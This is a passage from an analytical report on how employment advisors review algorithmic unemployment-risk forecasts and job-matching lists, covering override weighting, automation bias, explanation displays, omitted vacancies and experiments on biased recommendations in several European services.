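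If the advisor first estimates 120 days, sees the algorithm's estimate of 240 and settles on 180, then λ = (180 − 240) / (120 − 240) = 0.5. One case is weak evidence, especially if the first two numbers are close together, but a few dozen would show whether she tends towards 0.2 or towards 1.

Recording a view before seeing the advice can also reduce over-reliance by itself. In the alien puzzles, it cut the share of poor advice that rushed participants followed by 15 percentage points, but took about a third more time. People can still be misled after recording a view. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) covers the same kind of tumour-cell estimates as the time-pressure experiment, with 25% as the critical threshold. Medical experts gave their own figure before seeing the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led them to move their estimate across the threshold. This corrected a mistake in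 29 assessments and turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 38. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so its figures can't show how many more correct judgements the experts would have abandoned without recording their own view first.

If the advisor with 12 cases and 60 minutes needs one minute per case to record an estimate, she has time for one full check instead of two. Recording an estimate may also make an advisor more attached to it, which would make things worse with a senior advisor who already ignores the tool. A service might therefore do better to require estimates only from advisors who rely on the tool too heavily, or only in a random sample of cases.

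Training on known errors could help both groups, because it shows them how accurate the tool is. Suppose a trainer takes 20 closed cases at random and shows advisors the prediction and the actual outcome for each. If the true spread of the errors is 90 days, advisors would typically estimate it from these cases at between 76 and 104 days. The λ they would then choose, between 0.62 and 0.75, would still give a typical error within a day of the best possible. At three minutes per case, the exercise takes an hour.

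The trainer has to avoid picking the most extreme mistakes as examples. If the examples make the spread look like 180 days instead of 90, advisors will choose a λ of 0.9, and their typical error will be 55 days instead of 50. They would still do better than if they ignored the tool, but the training would have taught them to distrust it too much. Outcomes in closed cases also reflect any help people received, so some forecasts will look worse than they were. Besides adjusting λ, training can teach advisors which errors to look for. An advisor who has seen several forecasts fail because of an outdated health record will know to check for one. Planting errors in her queue before and after the course would show whether she finds more of them.

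Showing the uncertainty of each prediction also lets the advisor vary the weight from case to case. Suppose half of the tool's predictions have an error spread of 45 days and the other half a spread of 119, which gives the same overall accuracy as a spread of 90 for every prediction. If the advisor can't tell them apart, she uses λ = 0.69 for every case. If the screen shows the spread, she should use 0.36 for the precise predictions and 0.80 for the imprecise ones. This reduces her typical error over all cases from 50 days to about 46.

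That is a modest gain on average, but it can decide an individual case. If the 240-day prediction for the cook is precise, the advisor's revised estimate is 197 days and the cook gets coaching under the 180-day rule. If the prediction is vague, the revised estimate is 144 days and she searches independently. Reading the extra number takes only a few seconds, but the gain disappears if the tool is about equally unsure of everyone. A falsely narrow range would also make advisors rely on predictions they ought to question.

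In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that officials who defer to a machine fail in their duty to exercise judgement in high-stakes decisions, even if the machine is usually right. They propose two tools to slow people down: "reflection machines", which prompt users to examine their reasoning, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt a recommendation. They also discuss two explanations of automation bias, that people follow the machine as a mental shortcut and that they trust it too much. A prompt to think again is better suited to people taking a shortcut. An advisor who believes the tool knows better may think again and reach the same answer, so she first needs to see how often it has been wrong.

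## What the advisor knows and what the system shows

An advisor can improve a recommendation only if she has information the system lacks, or notices that the system used false information. A conversation with a cook looking for work, for example, might provide several kinds of information, some much easier to check than others.

| What the advisor learns | What would confirm it | How it can mislead |
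|---|---|---|
| A job is about to start | A contract or a start date | Offers fall through |
| A health problem | Which tasks the cook can and can't do | A diagnosis alone reveals little about her capacity to work |
| Care duties | The hours she is free | Advisors may assume a mother wants short hours without asking |
| Motivation | Applications sent, interviews attended | A nervous person can look uninterested |
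| Local employers want staff | A recent call to the school canteen | The knowledge dates quickly, and can turn into guesses about whom employers like |

A signed job contract is nearly conclusive evidence that a jobseeker will be employed, whatever the system forecasts. Of the things an advisor might consider, motivation is the most tempting to rely on and the weakest evidence, because advisors usually infer it from the jobseeker's manner, which varies with culture, language and how the last meeting went.

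Some advisors also override because of facts the system has already counted. If the model has lowered the cook's score because she is 52, an advisor who lowers it again for the same reason counts her age twice. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) examined which jobseeker characteristics were associated with overrides of a risk model at six European job centres. Advisors tended to raise the predicted risk for people from outside the EU, people from Portuguese-speaking African countries and people who had left school after ninth grade. They tended to lower it for graduates and first-time jobseekers. All of these characteristics were on file, so the overrides seem to reflect general beliefs about groups more than private information. Those beliefs might still have been right where the model was wrong, but an advisor who has nothing to add except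 the person's nationality should not change the score.

Sometimes the advisor knows that finding a job quickly is the wrong aim. Naja Holten Møller, who studied Danish job centres, argues in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers* that the most vulnerable people may be better served by having time frames clarified quickly. A perfect forecast of when they will find work would not help an advisor much to clarify those time frames.

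### Advisors, jobseekers and a model forecast the same people

*Predicting Re-Employment* (Van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compares three forecasts for 1,158 newly unemployed people in five German regions. The first was the jobseekers' own. Interviewers from an independent company phoned them four to six weeks after they became unemployed, in 2012 and early 2013, and asked for the percentage chance that they would have a job within six months. The second was the advisors' yes-or-no forecast, taken from the employment agency's records. The third came from a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, which the researchers trained on people who had become unemployed a year earlier.

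| Forecaster | Share expected to find work | Forecasts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% |
| Jobseekers | almost 80% | 63.0% |
| Advisors | 53% | 59.7% |

Just over 53% found a job, so predicting that everyone would find one would have been right about 53% of the time. The advisors predicted the total number who found work almost exactly, but they were right about individuals least often. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and the comparison is a little unfair to the advisors because they usually made their forecast around the first day of unemployment, some of their assessments dated from an earlier spell, and the people who found work fastest had dropped out of the sample by the time of the interview.

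None of the three is very good, but the model's accuracy is typical. In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024), models built on Swiss records from 2003 reached 64 to 65% accuracy without using anything caseworkers had added.

The value of review depends on what happens when the advisor and the model disagree. In the German data, they agreed on about 60 of every 100 people. In each of the other 40 cases, exactly one of the two must be right, and the gap in accuracy implies that the model was right in 22 or 23 and the advisor in 17 or 18. If the advisors had seen the model's forecast and overridden it every time they disagreed, they would have caught half of its errors (d ≈ 0.50) but replaced about a third of its correct forecasts with wrong ones (f ≈ 0.35), lowering accuracy by five points. These are rough estimates from rounded figures,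 and real advisors might change their minds on seeing the forecast, or override it only when they felt sure.

The advisors did, however, have some information that the model lacked. Van den Berg and colleagues measured how much of the variation in outcomes each combination of forecasts explained. The model alone explained 8.4%, the model and the advisors 10.2%, the model and the jobseekers 13.0%, and all three 14.0%. Adding the jobseekers' forecasts to the model improved it by more than twice as much as adding the advisors' did. The researchers also expanded the data to more than 1,800 variables, including monthly job histories going back 25 years, but performance hardly improved after roughly the first hundred variables.

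The best rule found was to expect a quick return to work only if both the model and the jobseeker expected it. It was right 66.2% of the time, 1.5 percentage points more often than the model alone, but nobody has tested it on new jobseekers. The advisor's opinion made no difference to this rule.

The rule works because the jobseekers' pessimism was more reliable than their optimism. By another rough calculation from the same figures, jobseekers were right about six times in ten when the model expected them to find a job and they did not, but only about four times in ten when they expected a job and the model did not. If the cook says she doesn't expect to find a job, her advisor should ask why, even if the system recommends independent search. If she says she is certain to find one, that is weaker evidence, because 48% of the German jobseekers said they were 100% sure.

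Evidence from elsewhere is more favourable to advisors. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling*, found that counsellors in Flanders appeared to have valuable private information about jobseekers' prospects, and in Fribourg advisors' forecasts were more informative than the algorithm's. How much advisors know beyond what the model captures probably depends on the service and on how good the model is.

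### A forecast depends on the help people get

One weakness of all these comparisons is that the outcome depends partly on what the advisor does next. If she sends the cook to coaching because she expects the cook to stay unemployed, and the coaching leads to a job, her forecast will look wrong in the records even though it was sound. Some of the German advisors also assumed in their forecasts that the agency would first do something about the person's motivation.

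The model has the same problem in another form. Suppose the cook has a 35% chance of finding work within six months without coaching and a 55% chance with it. If three-quarters of the people like her in the training data got coaching, the model will put her chance at 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 35% = 50%, which is wrong whether or not she gets coaching. If the service then cuts its coaching budget, the forecast will be too high even though nothing about the cook has changed. An advisor who knows about the cut has private information about the service, which may be more useful than her impressions of the jobseeker.

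Clinical risk scores have the same problem. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2022) uses intensive-care records and proposes showing each patient's risk together with the probability of future treatment that the score assumes. An employment service could do the same by displaying "50%, assuming a 75% chance of coaching". An advisor with no coaching place to offer would then know which way to adjust the number.

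### Correcting the record or overriding the result

If the advisor learns that the cook's back injury has healed, she can correct the entry and rerun the model, or leave the entry alone and override the recommendation. The cook may get the same help today either way, but the two choices leave different records.

If an advisor corrects a false entry, the new recommendation agrees with her decision, so the statistics show that she accepted the system's advice. Unless the service keeps the old entry, nobody can tell that she caught an error. If she overrides the recommendation instead, the disagreement is recorded, perhaps with a reason, but the false entry remains. The next advisor, who in Sweden is normally a stranger to the jobseeker, will get the same bad recommendation. The false entry will also go into the data for the next model.

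So the advisor should correct a wrong fact, and override the recommendation when the system has no field for a true one, such as the friend who is opening a café. Rerunning the model after a correction also shows whether the error mattered. If the system still recommends intensive support after the advisor deletes the back injury, the injury wasn't the reason, and the advisor needs another argument to override the recommendation.

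Advisors may, as in Poland, adjust inputs to get the result they want. A log of the old value, the new value, the evidence and both recommendations would make this easier to spot. It would also let the service count corrections alongside overrides. In Sweden, counting only overrides would miss the 5% of recommendations that reruns changed at first meetings.

### What to put on the screen

The simplest display is a category, which is quick to read but hides how close the case was to the cutoff, as it did in Sweden in 2022. A colour scale that shades gradually can show some of this, but a traffic light shows only one of three categories. A score shows close cases clearly but may look more exact than it is, so it is worth showing next to it how often such forecasts are right.

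Austria's employment service planned to show advisors one score for short-term prospects and another for long-term prospects, according to *The Role of Explanations in Supporting Novices in Individual and Collective Deliberations about AI* (2024). The service put the system on hold in 2021 over privacy objections, before any advisor had used it.

The system may also show reasons, usually a list of the inputs that moved the score most. Bauer and colleagues, who are designing the German matching prototype, treat explainability as a precondition for human oversight. But a list of reasons describes the model's calculation, which can be correct even when the forecast is wrong. The cook's list might read "age, occupation, postcode" whether or not her friend is about to hire her. The list can still expose a false input. If "back injury" appears on it, the advisor can ask the cook about her back.

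Lists of reasons can also lead advisors to mistake correlations for causes. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) suggests that these lists could help officials choose between types of support, but concedes that they "are not truly causal". If the cook's postcode counts against her, moving house won't necessarily improve her chances of finding work. The order of the list can also be an artifact of the method. Wan and colleagues point out that SHAP, a popular technique, divides the credit for a score among the inputs, so adding inputs closely related to age can push age itself down the list.

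### What reasons did to advisors' decisions in Portugal

The best test of showing employment advisors the reasons for a score took place at the six job centres already mentioned. The researchers identify the country only as an EU member, but the screens were in Portuguese and most of the team worked at a university in Lisbon. From October 2019 to June 2020, advisors had to run a model for each new jobseeker and look at its estimate of the person's risk of being unemployed for a year or more. All advisors saw the score and a risk category (low, medium or high). The 79 advisors at three randomly chosen centres also saw the six inputs that mattered most to the score, while the 77 at the other three centres did not. Advisors then kept or replaced the model's category and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

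Overall, showing advisors the system's reasons slightly raised their confidence but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions, according to *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021).

Wan and colleagues also found that reasons raised advisors' confidence when they matched the characteristics advisors themselves relied on. When advisors already believed in at least four of the six listed inputs, confidence rose by 0.28 points on the five-point scale relative to cases where they believed in none. Such a match is a poor reason for more confidence, because the advisor and the model may both be wrong.

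Advisors made worse decisions when the model's reasons clashed with their own beliefs. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk, and checked in December 2021 what had become of the jobseekers. The model tended to associate a university education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, whereas advisors believed the opposite. When education wasn't among the top six inputs, advisors who saw reasons were right about 3.5 percentage points less often than those who saw none. When a university education was among those inputs, the gap widened by another 10 points.

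Most of the extra damage came from overrides. Among advisors who saw no reasons, lowering the rating of a graduate of this kind was 16 points less likely to be right than leaving it unchanged. The gap was 28 points among those who saw "university education" on the screen (both figures are sums of the study's coefficients). Wan and colleagues think the clash drew advisors' attention to the degree and away from everything else. They also note that these advisors never heard how their assessments turned out, so they couldn't learn that the model might be right about graduates.

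The result should be read with caution because each group had only three centres and the pandemic began halfway through the experiment. Local differences could explain part of the result, although comparing graduates with others at the same centres removes some of those differences. People whose risk an advisor had marked down may also have received less help and stayed unemployed for that reason, which would make the overrides look worse than they were. Still, the experiment gave no evidence that reasons helped advisors catch errors.

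Studies outside employment services have found similar results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 3,800 participants saw models that worked identically but showed different amounts of their workings. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to read. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) bases its conclusion on a field study at a fashion company.

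A service that wants advisors to find errors might do better to show them the values the model used and the date of each, such as "back injury, recorded 2019". Advisors could then also see what the model didn't use, which would reduce double counting. This idea follows from the argument above but still needs a trial, preferably with planted errors, because advisors' satisfaction with a display doesn't show whether they catch more mistakes.

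### The jobseeker as a second reviewer

The person a false entry describes is usually best placed to find it. But the practical mechanisms of oversight seldom include that person, and the "human" in human oversight is mostly the official, according to a presentation published by NERI (2026), an Irish research institute.

What the advisor can correct depends on what the service tells her. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* is a linguistic study of the letters in which the Swedish service explains its decisions about coaching. It analyses the letters phrase by phrase and compares them with how the system reached its results. The study builds on Berman and colleagues (2024), who assessed the same system against criteria such as interpretability, accountability and fairness.

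A typical letter tells the jobseeker that the service has used statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market" and lists four factors, such as length of unemployment and city of residence, but not their values. Someone whose record wrongly shows eight months of unemployment instead of two can't discover this from the words "your unemployment duration". The letter doesn't mention the cutoffs either, so someone turned down because the service changed a cutoff will think the decision was about her.

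The letter can list a factor as a reason for refusing coaching even when that factor counted towards offering it. For example, the system rates a 50-year-old with a 40% chance of work, who has been unemployed for two weeks, as too near the job market for coaching. Her age lowered her estimated chance and so counted towards coaching, but the letter lists it as a reason for the refusal. Length of unemployment always comes first on the list, by design, whatever its weight in the case. The other factors are ranked by LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction and can give different rankings for the same prediction.

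The advisor can't fix any of this, because the service tells staff not to edit the automatic text. She may also struggle to understand it. The study describes a ranked list of ten factors on the advisor's screen, which Rambjer dates to the 2023 model. It also quotes an advisor from an earlier evaluation who sometimes could not work out what had decided the outcome.

For comparison, the researchers cite a letter in which Sweden's social insurance agency told a person on disability compensation that they had worked 24 hours a week for more than three months, that half compensation requires the loss of at least half one's capacity to work, and that they would therefore get a quarter. The recipient can dispute the hours, or argue that the hours don't show what the agency thinks they show. The coaching letters omit such values for every reader, so they give jobseekers nothing comparable to dispute.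 How much people misunderstand the letters is unknown, because the researchers analysed the wording and did not ask jobseekers to read it.

The study proposes showing a person's need for support as a number from 0 to 10, alongside the range that qualifies for coaching, and letting jobseekers test questions such as "What if I move to Stockholm?" People can also use this openness to get the result they want, as some did with Poland's leaked questionnaire. The risk is smallest for checkable facts, like a date or a diploma, and largest for opinions.

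Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues, in *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment*, found that Denmark's risk model relies directly on one such opinion, the jobseeker's own estimate of how long finding work will take. The German results suggest that this estimate is valuable if people answer honestly. But a jobseeker who suspects that a pessimistic answer will bring compulsory coaching may give an optimistic one. Van den Berg and colleagues recommend that somebody outside the employment agency ask the question.

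The best time for the cook to object is during the meeting, before the advisor has decided. Reading through 26 inputs together might take three or four minutes, and she could point out the healed injury at once. Objecting afterwards is harder, especially for people refused coaching, because the Swedish service sends them a written explanation only if they ask for one.

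## Reviewing ranked lists of vacancies and candidates

An advisor who rejects the risk category a system assigns has only two or three others to choose from. A matching system gives her a short list from a database that may hold hundreds of thousands of vacancies. She can read every entry and strike out the bad ones, but she can't see the vacancies the system left out.

### How a system scores and ranks vacancies

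A simple way to score how well a vacancy fits a jobseeker is a weighted sum, and the list shows only the vacancies with the highest scores. Suppose occupation and skills have a weight of 0.3 each, distance and hours 0.15 each, and past behaviour 0.1. Past behaviour here means how closely a vacancy resembles those the jobseeker has clicked on before. For the cook from the closed restaurant, four vacancies might score like this:

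| Vacancy | Occupation | Skills | Distance | Hours | Past behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant cook | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.820 |
| School canteen cook | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.755 |
| Assistant in a kitchen shop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.645 |
| Quality checker in a food factory | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.630 |

If the list shows only three vacancies, the factory job is left out, although it has the best hours and uses most of her skills. She has never clicked on a factory job, perhaps because she never thought to look for one. Without the past-behaviour term, the canteen job would come first and the factory job would replace the shop job on the list.

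The Dutch municipality of Delft has published an unusually full description of a working system. Its employment service, Werkse!, began piloting a tool called Matchplaats in April 2026. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Matching jobseekers with vacancies*, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o first turns the jobseeker's CV, file and interview reports into a profile of skills, interests and limitations. It does the same with vacancy texts, some of them from sites such as Indeed and LinkedIn.

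Two older techniques then compare the profiles. Word2Vec represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts, such as "cook" and "chef", get similar numbers. BM25 looks for shared keywords and gives rare ones more weight. In simplified form, the weight of a keyword is

ln(number of vacancies / number of vacancies that contain the word)

If 5,000 of 10,000 vacancies mention "flexible" and only 50 mention "allergens", then "flexible" has a weight of about 0.7 and "allergens" has a weight of 5.3. Matchplaats ranks the vacancies by a weighted average of the two techniques' results. It can also rank jobseekers for a vacancy.

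The advisor goes through the proposed matches on a screen that shows how much each criterion, such as "creativity" or "no lifting", contributed to the score. She picks the ones she finds suitable and discusses them with the jobseeker. If he is interested, she introduces him to the employer. Jobseekers can opt out, in which case the advisor looks for vacancies by hand, as she did before.

Under the municipality's rules, advisors always check the tool's suggestions. But the municipality uses the tool partly because there are too many vacancies and jobseekers for advisors to go through by hand, so they can't check whether the tool has missed something.

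### Suitable vacancies that never appear

Suppose 40 vacancies would suit the cook. The system shows her advisor ten vacancies, of which six are suitable. The advisor removes the four unsuitable ones, which raises the suitable share of the list from 60% to 100%. Coverage, the share of all suitable vacancies that are on the list, stays at 6 in 40, or 15%. A service that measures only the suitable share of the list would count this as a perfect review.

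Low coverage isn't always a problem, since the cook needs only one job and even a list of ten suitable vacancies would cover only a quarter of the 40 suitable vacancies available. But it can reduce her chance of finding work. Suppose each application for a suitable vacancy has an independent 5% chance of success, and applications for unsuitable ones have none. If she applies for the six suitable jobs on the list, she has a 26% chance of getting at least one. Removing the four unsuitable entries would save her time but leave that chance unchanged, while replacing them with suitable vacancies and applying for those too would raise it to 40%.

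Omissions do more harm if the missing vacancies are better than the ones on the list, or if the same kind of job is always missing. Suppose the language model turns "had back trouble some years ago" in the cook's file into "no lifting" in her profile. Every canteen job might then rank too low to make the list, and the ten vacancies listed would look sensible for someone who can't lift. The advisor is more likely to notice this mistake by reading the profile than by reading the list.

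An advisor cannot realistically check the whole database herself. Radix (2019), the company behind the Flemish system JobNet, counted 194,417 active vacancies and 318,226 active jobseekers. At three seconds per vacancy, she would need 162 hours, about a month's work, to look through every vacancy for one jobseeker.

Strict filters make omissions more common. Germany's current system compares employers' requirements with jobseekers' profiles in both directions. Bauer and colleagues report that it can exclude many viable candidates and vacancies if employers ask for too much or jobseekers enter too little information. Suppose a suitable person's record shows each required item with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. She would pass a filter that requires three items 73% of the time, but one that requires eight only 43% of the time.

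An advisor can find omissions with less reading if she chooses which vacancies to check. If 1,000 vacancies are within the cook's reach and 34 suitable ones are among the 990 left off the list, she would have to read about 29 at random to find one. She would probably do better with vacancies that failed only one requirement. If 15 of 60 such vacancies are suitable, she would find one in every four she reads. She could also relax one limit, for example by raising the maximum journey from 30 minutes to 45, and see which vacancies are added.

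A service could test whether advisors notice when a list leaves out a suitable vacancy. It could take a closed case in which a jobseeker found a good job on her own, remove that vacancy from the list, and see whether advisors propose anything like it.

Other omissions are visible only across many lists. Bauer and colleagues cite an audit of a French job recommender that found slightly higher recall, or coverage, for women than for men. An advisor who sees one jobseeker at a time could not notice such a difference. Delft has a separate program that compares match rates by age, gender and language, and raises an alert if a group gets fewer matches or the tool keeps steering its members towards one sector. This check is useful, but it wouldn't reveal a tool that misses 85% of the suitable vacancies for everybody.

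### Who sees the list first

German researchers are developing a replacement for the strict two-way matching. Their prototype predicts both the chance that an employer will hire the jobseeker and the quality of the match, measured by wages and how long the job lasts. The vacancy with the better hiring chance can be the worse match. A vacancy with a 20% chance of a six-month job yields 1.2 expected months of work, while one with a 10% chance of a two-year job yields 2.4. A ranking by hiring chances alone puts the first vacancy above the second and may leave the second off the list.

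The researchers showed advisors two invented career histories, each with the model's top five recommendations. The advisors found the higher-ranked suggestions plausible and thought the tool gave a fuller picture of the labour market than the current system. They may be right about the fuller picture, but five recommendations are too few to judge it. The German design does at least have advisors and jobseekers review the suggestions together, and the advisors insisted that the suggestions not be binding.

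In Flanders, jobseekers see suggestions on their own page. Radix's 2019 slides show vacancies picked by advisors and employers next to ones based on the person's profile or on what similar jobseekers liked. An advisor can add to what the algorithm offers, but the jobseeker may have acted on a suggestion before any advisor sees it. Computable, a Belgian trade publication, reports that a new tool, Talent API, replaces JobNet. It can suggest jobs from little more than experience and location, and uses visitors' browsing behaviour to find similar jobs. This helps people whose profiles contain little information, but it may also keep them close to the jobs they already look at.

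France Travail, the French public employment service, has tried tools that contact candidates directly. In regional pilots that began in May 2024, one called Gojob picked the best candidate for a vacancy and wrote to them, according to the trade union federation Solidaires (2024). Another, MatchFT, uses generative AI to help pre-select candidates by text message, according to *France Travail makes AI a new accelerator*, by its supplier Sopra Steria. If people who don't answer the text drop out, an advisor reviewing the remaining candidates will not see their names. In December 2025 a French MP, Frappé (2025), asked the government how it would ensure that the service's algorithms offer people jobs that fit them.

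The service planned for England would give advisors a less prominent role. The UK government's *Jobs and careers service* promises "smart job matching and access to human support when needed". Jobseekers would presumably have to notice that they need support, but someone who sees ten plausible vacancies has little reason to suspect that better ones are missing.

### Suggestions and compulsory referrals

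The harm from a poor list depends on what the jobseeker has to do with it. Four unsuitable suggestions take the cook a few minutes to read. If they are referrals that oblige her to apply, as in Sweden, and each application takes two hours, she loses a full working day. She may be sanctioned if she refuses, and if she applies, four employers have to read applications that won't lead to a hire.

If a list of vacancies is only a suggestion, the jobseeker can ignore a bad entry herself, so the advisor adds little by removing it. Removing a good entry by mistake may do harm, because the jobseeker can't apply for a job she never sees. The advisor would do better to leave doubtful entries in, perhaps with a note, and spend her time looking for missing ones. If referrals are compulsory, she should remove doubtful entries or turn them into suggestions. Approving a bad referral also makes it harder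 for the jobseeker to object, since a refusal then looks like unwillingness to work.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions planned a trial of AI job matching at its jobcentres. Robotics & Innovation's *UK's Jobcentre Plus to trial AI-powered employment matchmaker* quotes the department as saying that taking part was voluntary and that benefit claimants would not risk a sanction for not using the service.

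The distinction between suggesting a vacancy and referring someone to it may be harder to maintain in the new service. DWP's *Building a modern employment service* (2026) says the department will be able to see which activities people have carried out and how they are meeting the commitments they agreed with their advisor. If one of those commitments is to apply for a certain number of jobs, an advisor might ask why someone ignored ten vacancies that the system listed as suitable. People would then feel some of the same pressure to apply as they would after a referral, even though nobody had checked the suggestions as carefully.

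### Experiments with biased recommendations

Most experiments on people reviewing AI recommendations of this kind come from hiring, where the reviewer chooses between candidates. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) tested whether reviewers correct racial bias. They recruited 575 people online in the United States and obtained usable data from 528. The résumés were for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth had a résumé written for a different job.

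The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so an unbiased reviewer should choose a white majority about half the time. Participants first chose without AI, then saw recommendations with varying amounts of bias. For the eight well-paid occupations, the results were:

| AI recommendations | Recommendations that favoured white candidates | Chance that participants chose more white candidates |
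|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Even those who considered the recommendations poor often moved towards them.

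The design gave participants little reason to disagree with the recommendation, although the result looks like extreme automation bias. If four candidates are equally good, following the recommendation is a reasonable way to break the tie and involves no visible mistake. The discrimination appears only when someone adds up the choices, so reviewers who look at one shortlist at a time can approve a series of defensible decisions that together exclude a group.

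The participants were also not especially careful. In 15% of the original rounds, they chose the candidate with the wrong résumé, whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds and others affected by a programming error, which left 1,526.

Professionals followed recommendations much less in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The human resources staff chose whom to hire from each of 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The bankers made similar choices about whom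 to lend to.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third were given a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest were given a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both AIs equally often, so the warning made no apparent difference.

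Participants didn't follow either the fair or the generic AI very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Its recommendations still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided without AI favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

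The two experiments found different levels of reliance on recommendations, probably in large part because the tasks differed. The Italian and German applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, so participants had their own reasons to prefer one, and they had money at stake. The American participants chose between near-identical candidates under time pressure. But in both experiments, the AI's bias affected the outcome. A shift of five percentage points is hard to notice in 12 decisions, but in 1,000 it means 550 choices in line with the AI's bias and 450 against it.

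### From hiring to employment services

These findings apply most directly when an advisor ranks jobseekers for a vacancy, as Delft's tool allows. Her job is then much like a recruiter's, and someone she leaves out may never learn of the vacancy. A service should expect her to pass on some of the ranking's bias and check her choices across many vacancies, instead of relying on her to notice the bias in each one.

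These findings apply less well to a list of vacancies for one jobseeker. The advisor isn't choosing between people, and she can ask the jobseeker whether a vacancy suits him. He also has a strong interest in the answer, which the online participants lacked. But bias is harder to see here. If a tool shows care jobs to women and warehouse jobs to men with the same skills, each list may look reasonable on its own.

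In both experiments, reviewers also saw every candidate and could choose any of them, including those the AI rated lower. An advisor can't do this when the system hides everyone below a cutoff, so the experiments tested an easier task and may understate how much bias gets through. However, an advisor who knows the local jobseekers might remember someone missing from the list.

Feedback would help with either task. In follow-up interviews, professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they rarely learned whether decisions had been right and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. An employment service can provide some feedback by telling advisors which of the vacancies they removed were later filled by similar jobseekers, and which jobs their clients found outside the list.

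### Recommendations without an advisor

Trials that send recommendations straight to jobseekers show what matching can do by itself. Körtner and Bonoli describe two, with different results. In one, Belot and colleagues showed jobseekers alternative occupations that might suit them, along with vacancies in those occupations. The jobseekers searched more broadly and got more interviews. This supports the idea that an algorithm can find jobs like the cook's factory vacancy, which she would have overlooked, although more interviews don't necessarily lead to more jobs.

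The other trial tested Bob Emploi, an online adviser that the non-profit Bayes Impact developed with the French employment service. It asked jobseekers for information and predicted their chances in different sectors and areas. A large evaluation found that it had limited effects on how people searched and none on whether they found work. Comparing the two trials shows that sensible recommendations are not enough by themselves, but not which feature mattered, because the tools gave different advice to different people.

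Bayes Impact was also one of three firms in the British trial. Computer Weekly reports that the department randomly selected the claimants it referred to the firms, which would allow a fair comparison with those it did not refer.

None of these trials gave some jobseekers a list that an advisor had reviewed and others the same list unreviewed, so they do not show how much the advisor adds. A service could find out by randomly assigning jobseekers to three groups. The first would get the system's list unchanged. For the second, advisors could only remove vacancies, and for the third they could also add some. Comparing the first two groups would show the value of removing bad entries, and comparing the last two would show the value of adding missing ones.

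The trial would have to be large. If 40% of the first group find work within six months, detecting a rise to 42% with the usual 80% probability would require about 9,500 people per group. Flanders had more than ten times as many active jobseekers in 2019 as the whole trial would need. Advisors would also need to spend the same amount of time with all three groups, because extra meetings can help people find work whatever is on the list.

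## Two Swiss trials in which advisors kept full discretion

In two randomised trials in Swiss employment offices, advisors could see a system's output and were free to use or ignore it. In 2005 the system suggested programmes, and advisors ignored the suggestions. In 2013 and 2014 a different system only forecast how long people would stay unemployed. Advisors did respond to these forecasts, but by helping the people predicted to be unemployed for the shortest time.

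### The 2005 trial

Switzerland built up its labour market programmes in the 1990s, but evaluations then found that they did moderate good at best. Earlier research also suggested that advisors matched people to programmes about as well as random assignment would. It seemed that a targeting tool could help considerably, so the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs ran a trial in 21 offices from early summer to December 2005.

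Behncke and colleagues built the tool, called Statistically Assisted Programme Selection (SAPS), from the records of 460,442 former jobseekers. For each current jobseeker, it predicted how many of the next 12 months they would spend in stable employment (a job lasting at least three months) if they started a given kind of programme now. One jobseeker's screen, for example, might show 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with a computer course, 5.7 with further training and 2.7 with a job-search course. The screen marked the best option in green, or several options if their predictions were statistically indistinguishable. Advisors were told to pick a green option, preferably the one with the highest number, but they were free to choose otherwise. The system updated its predictions every two weeks.

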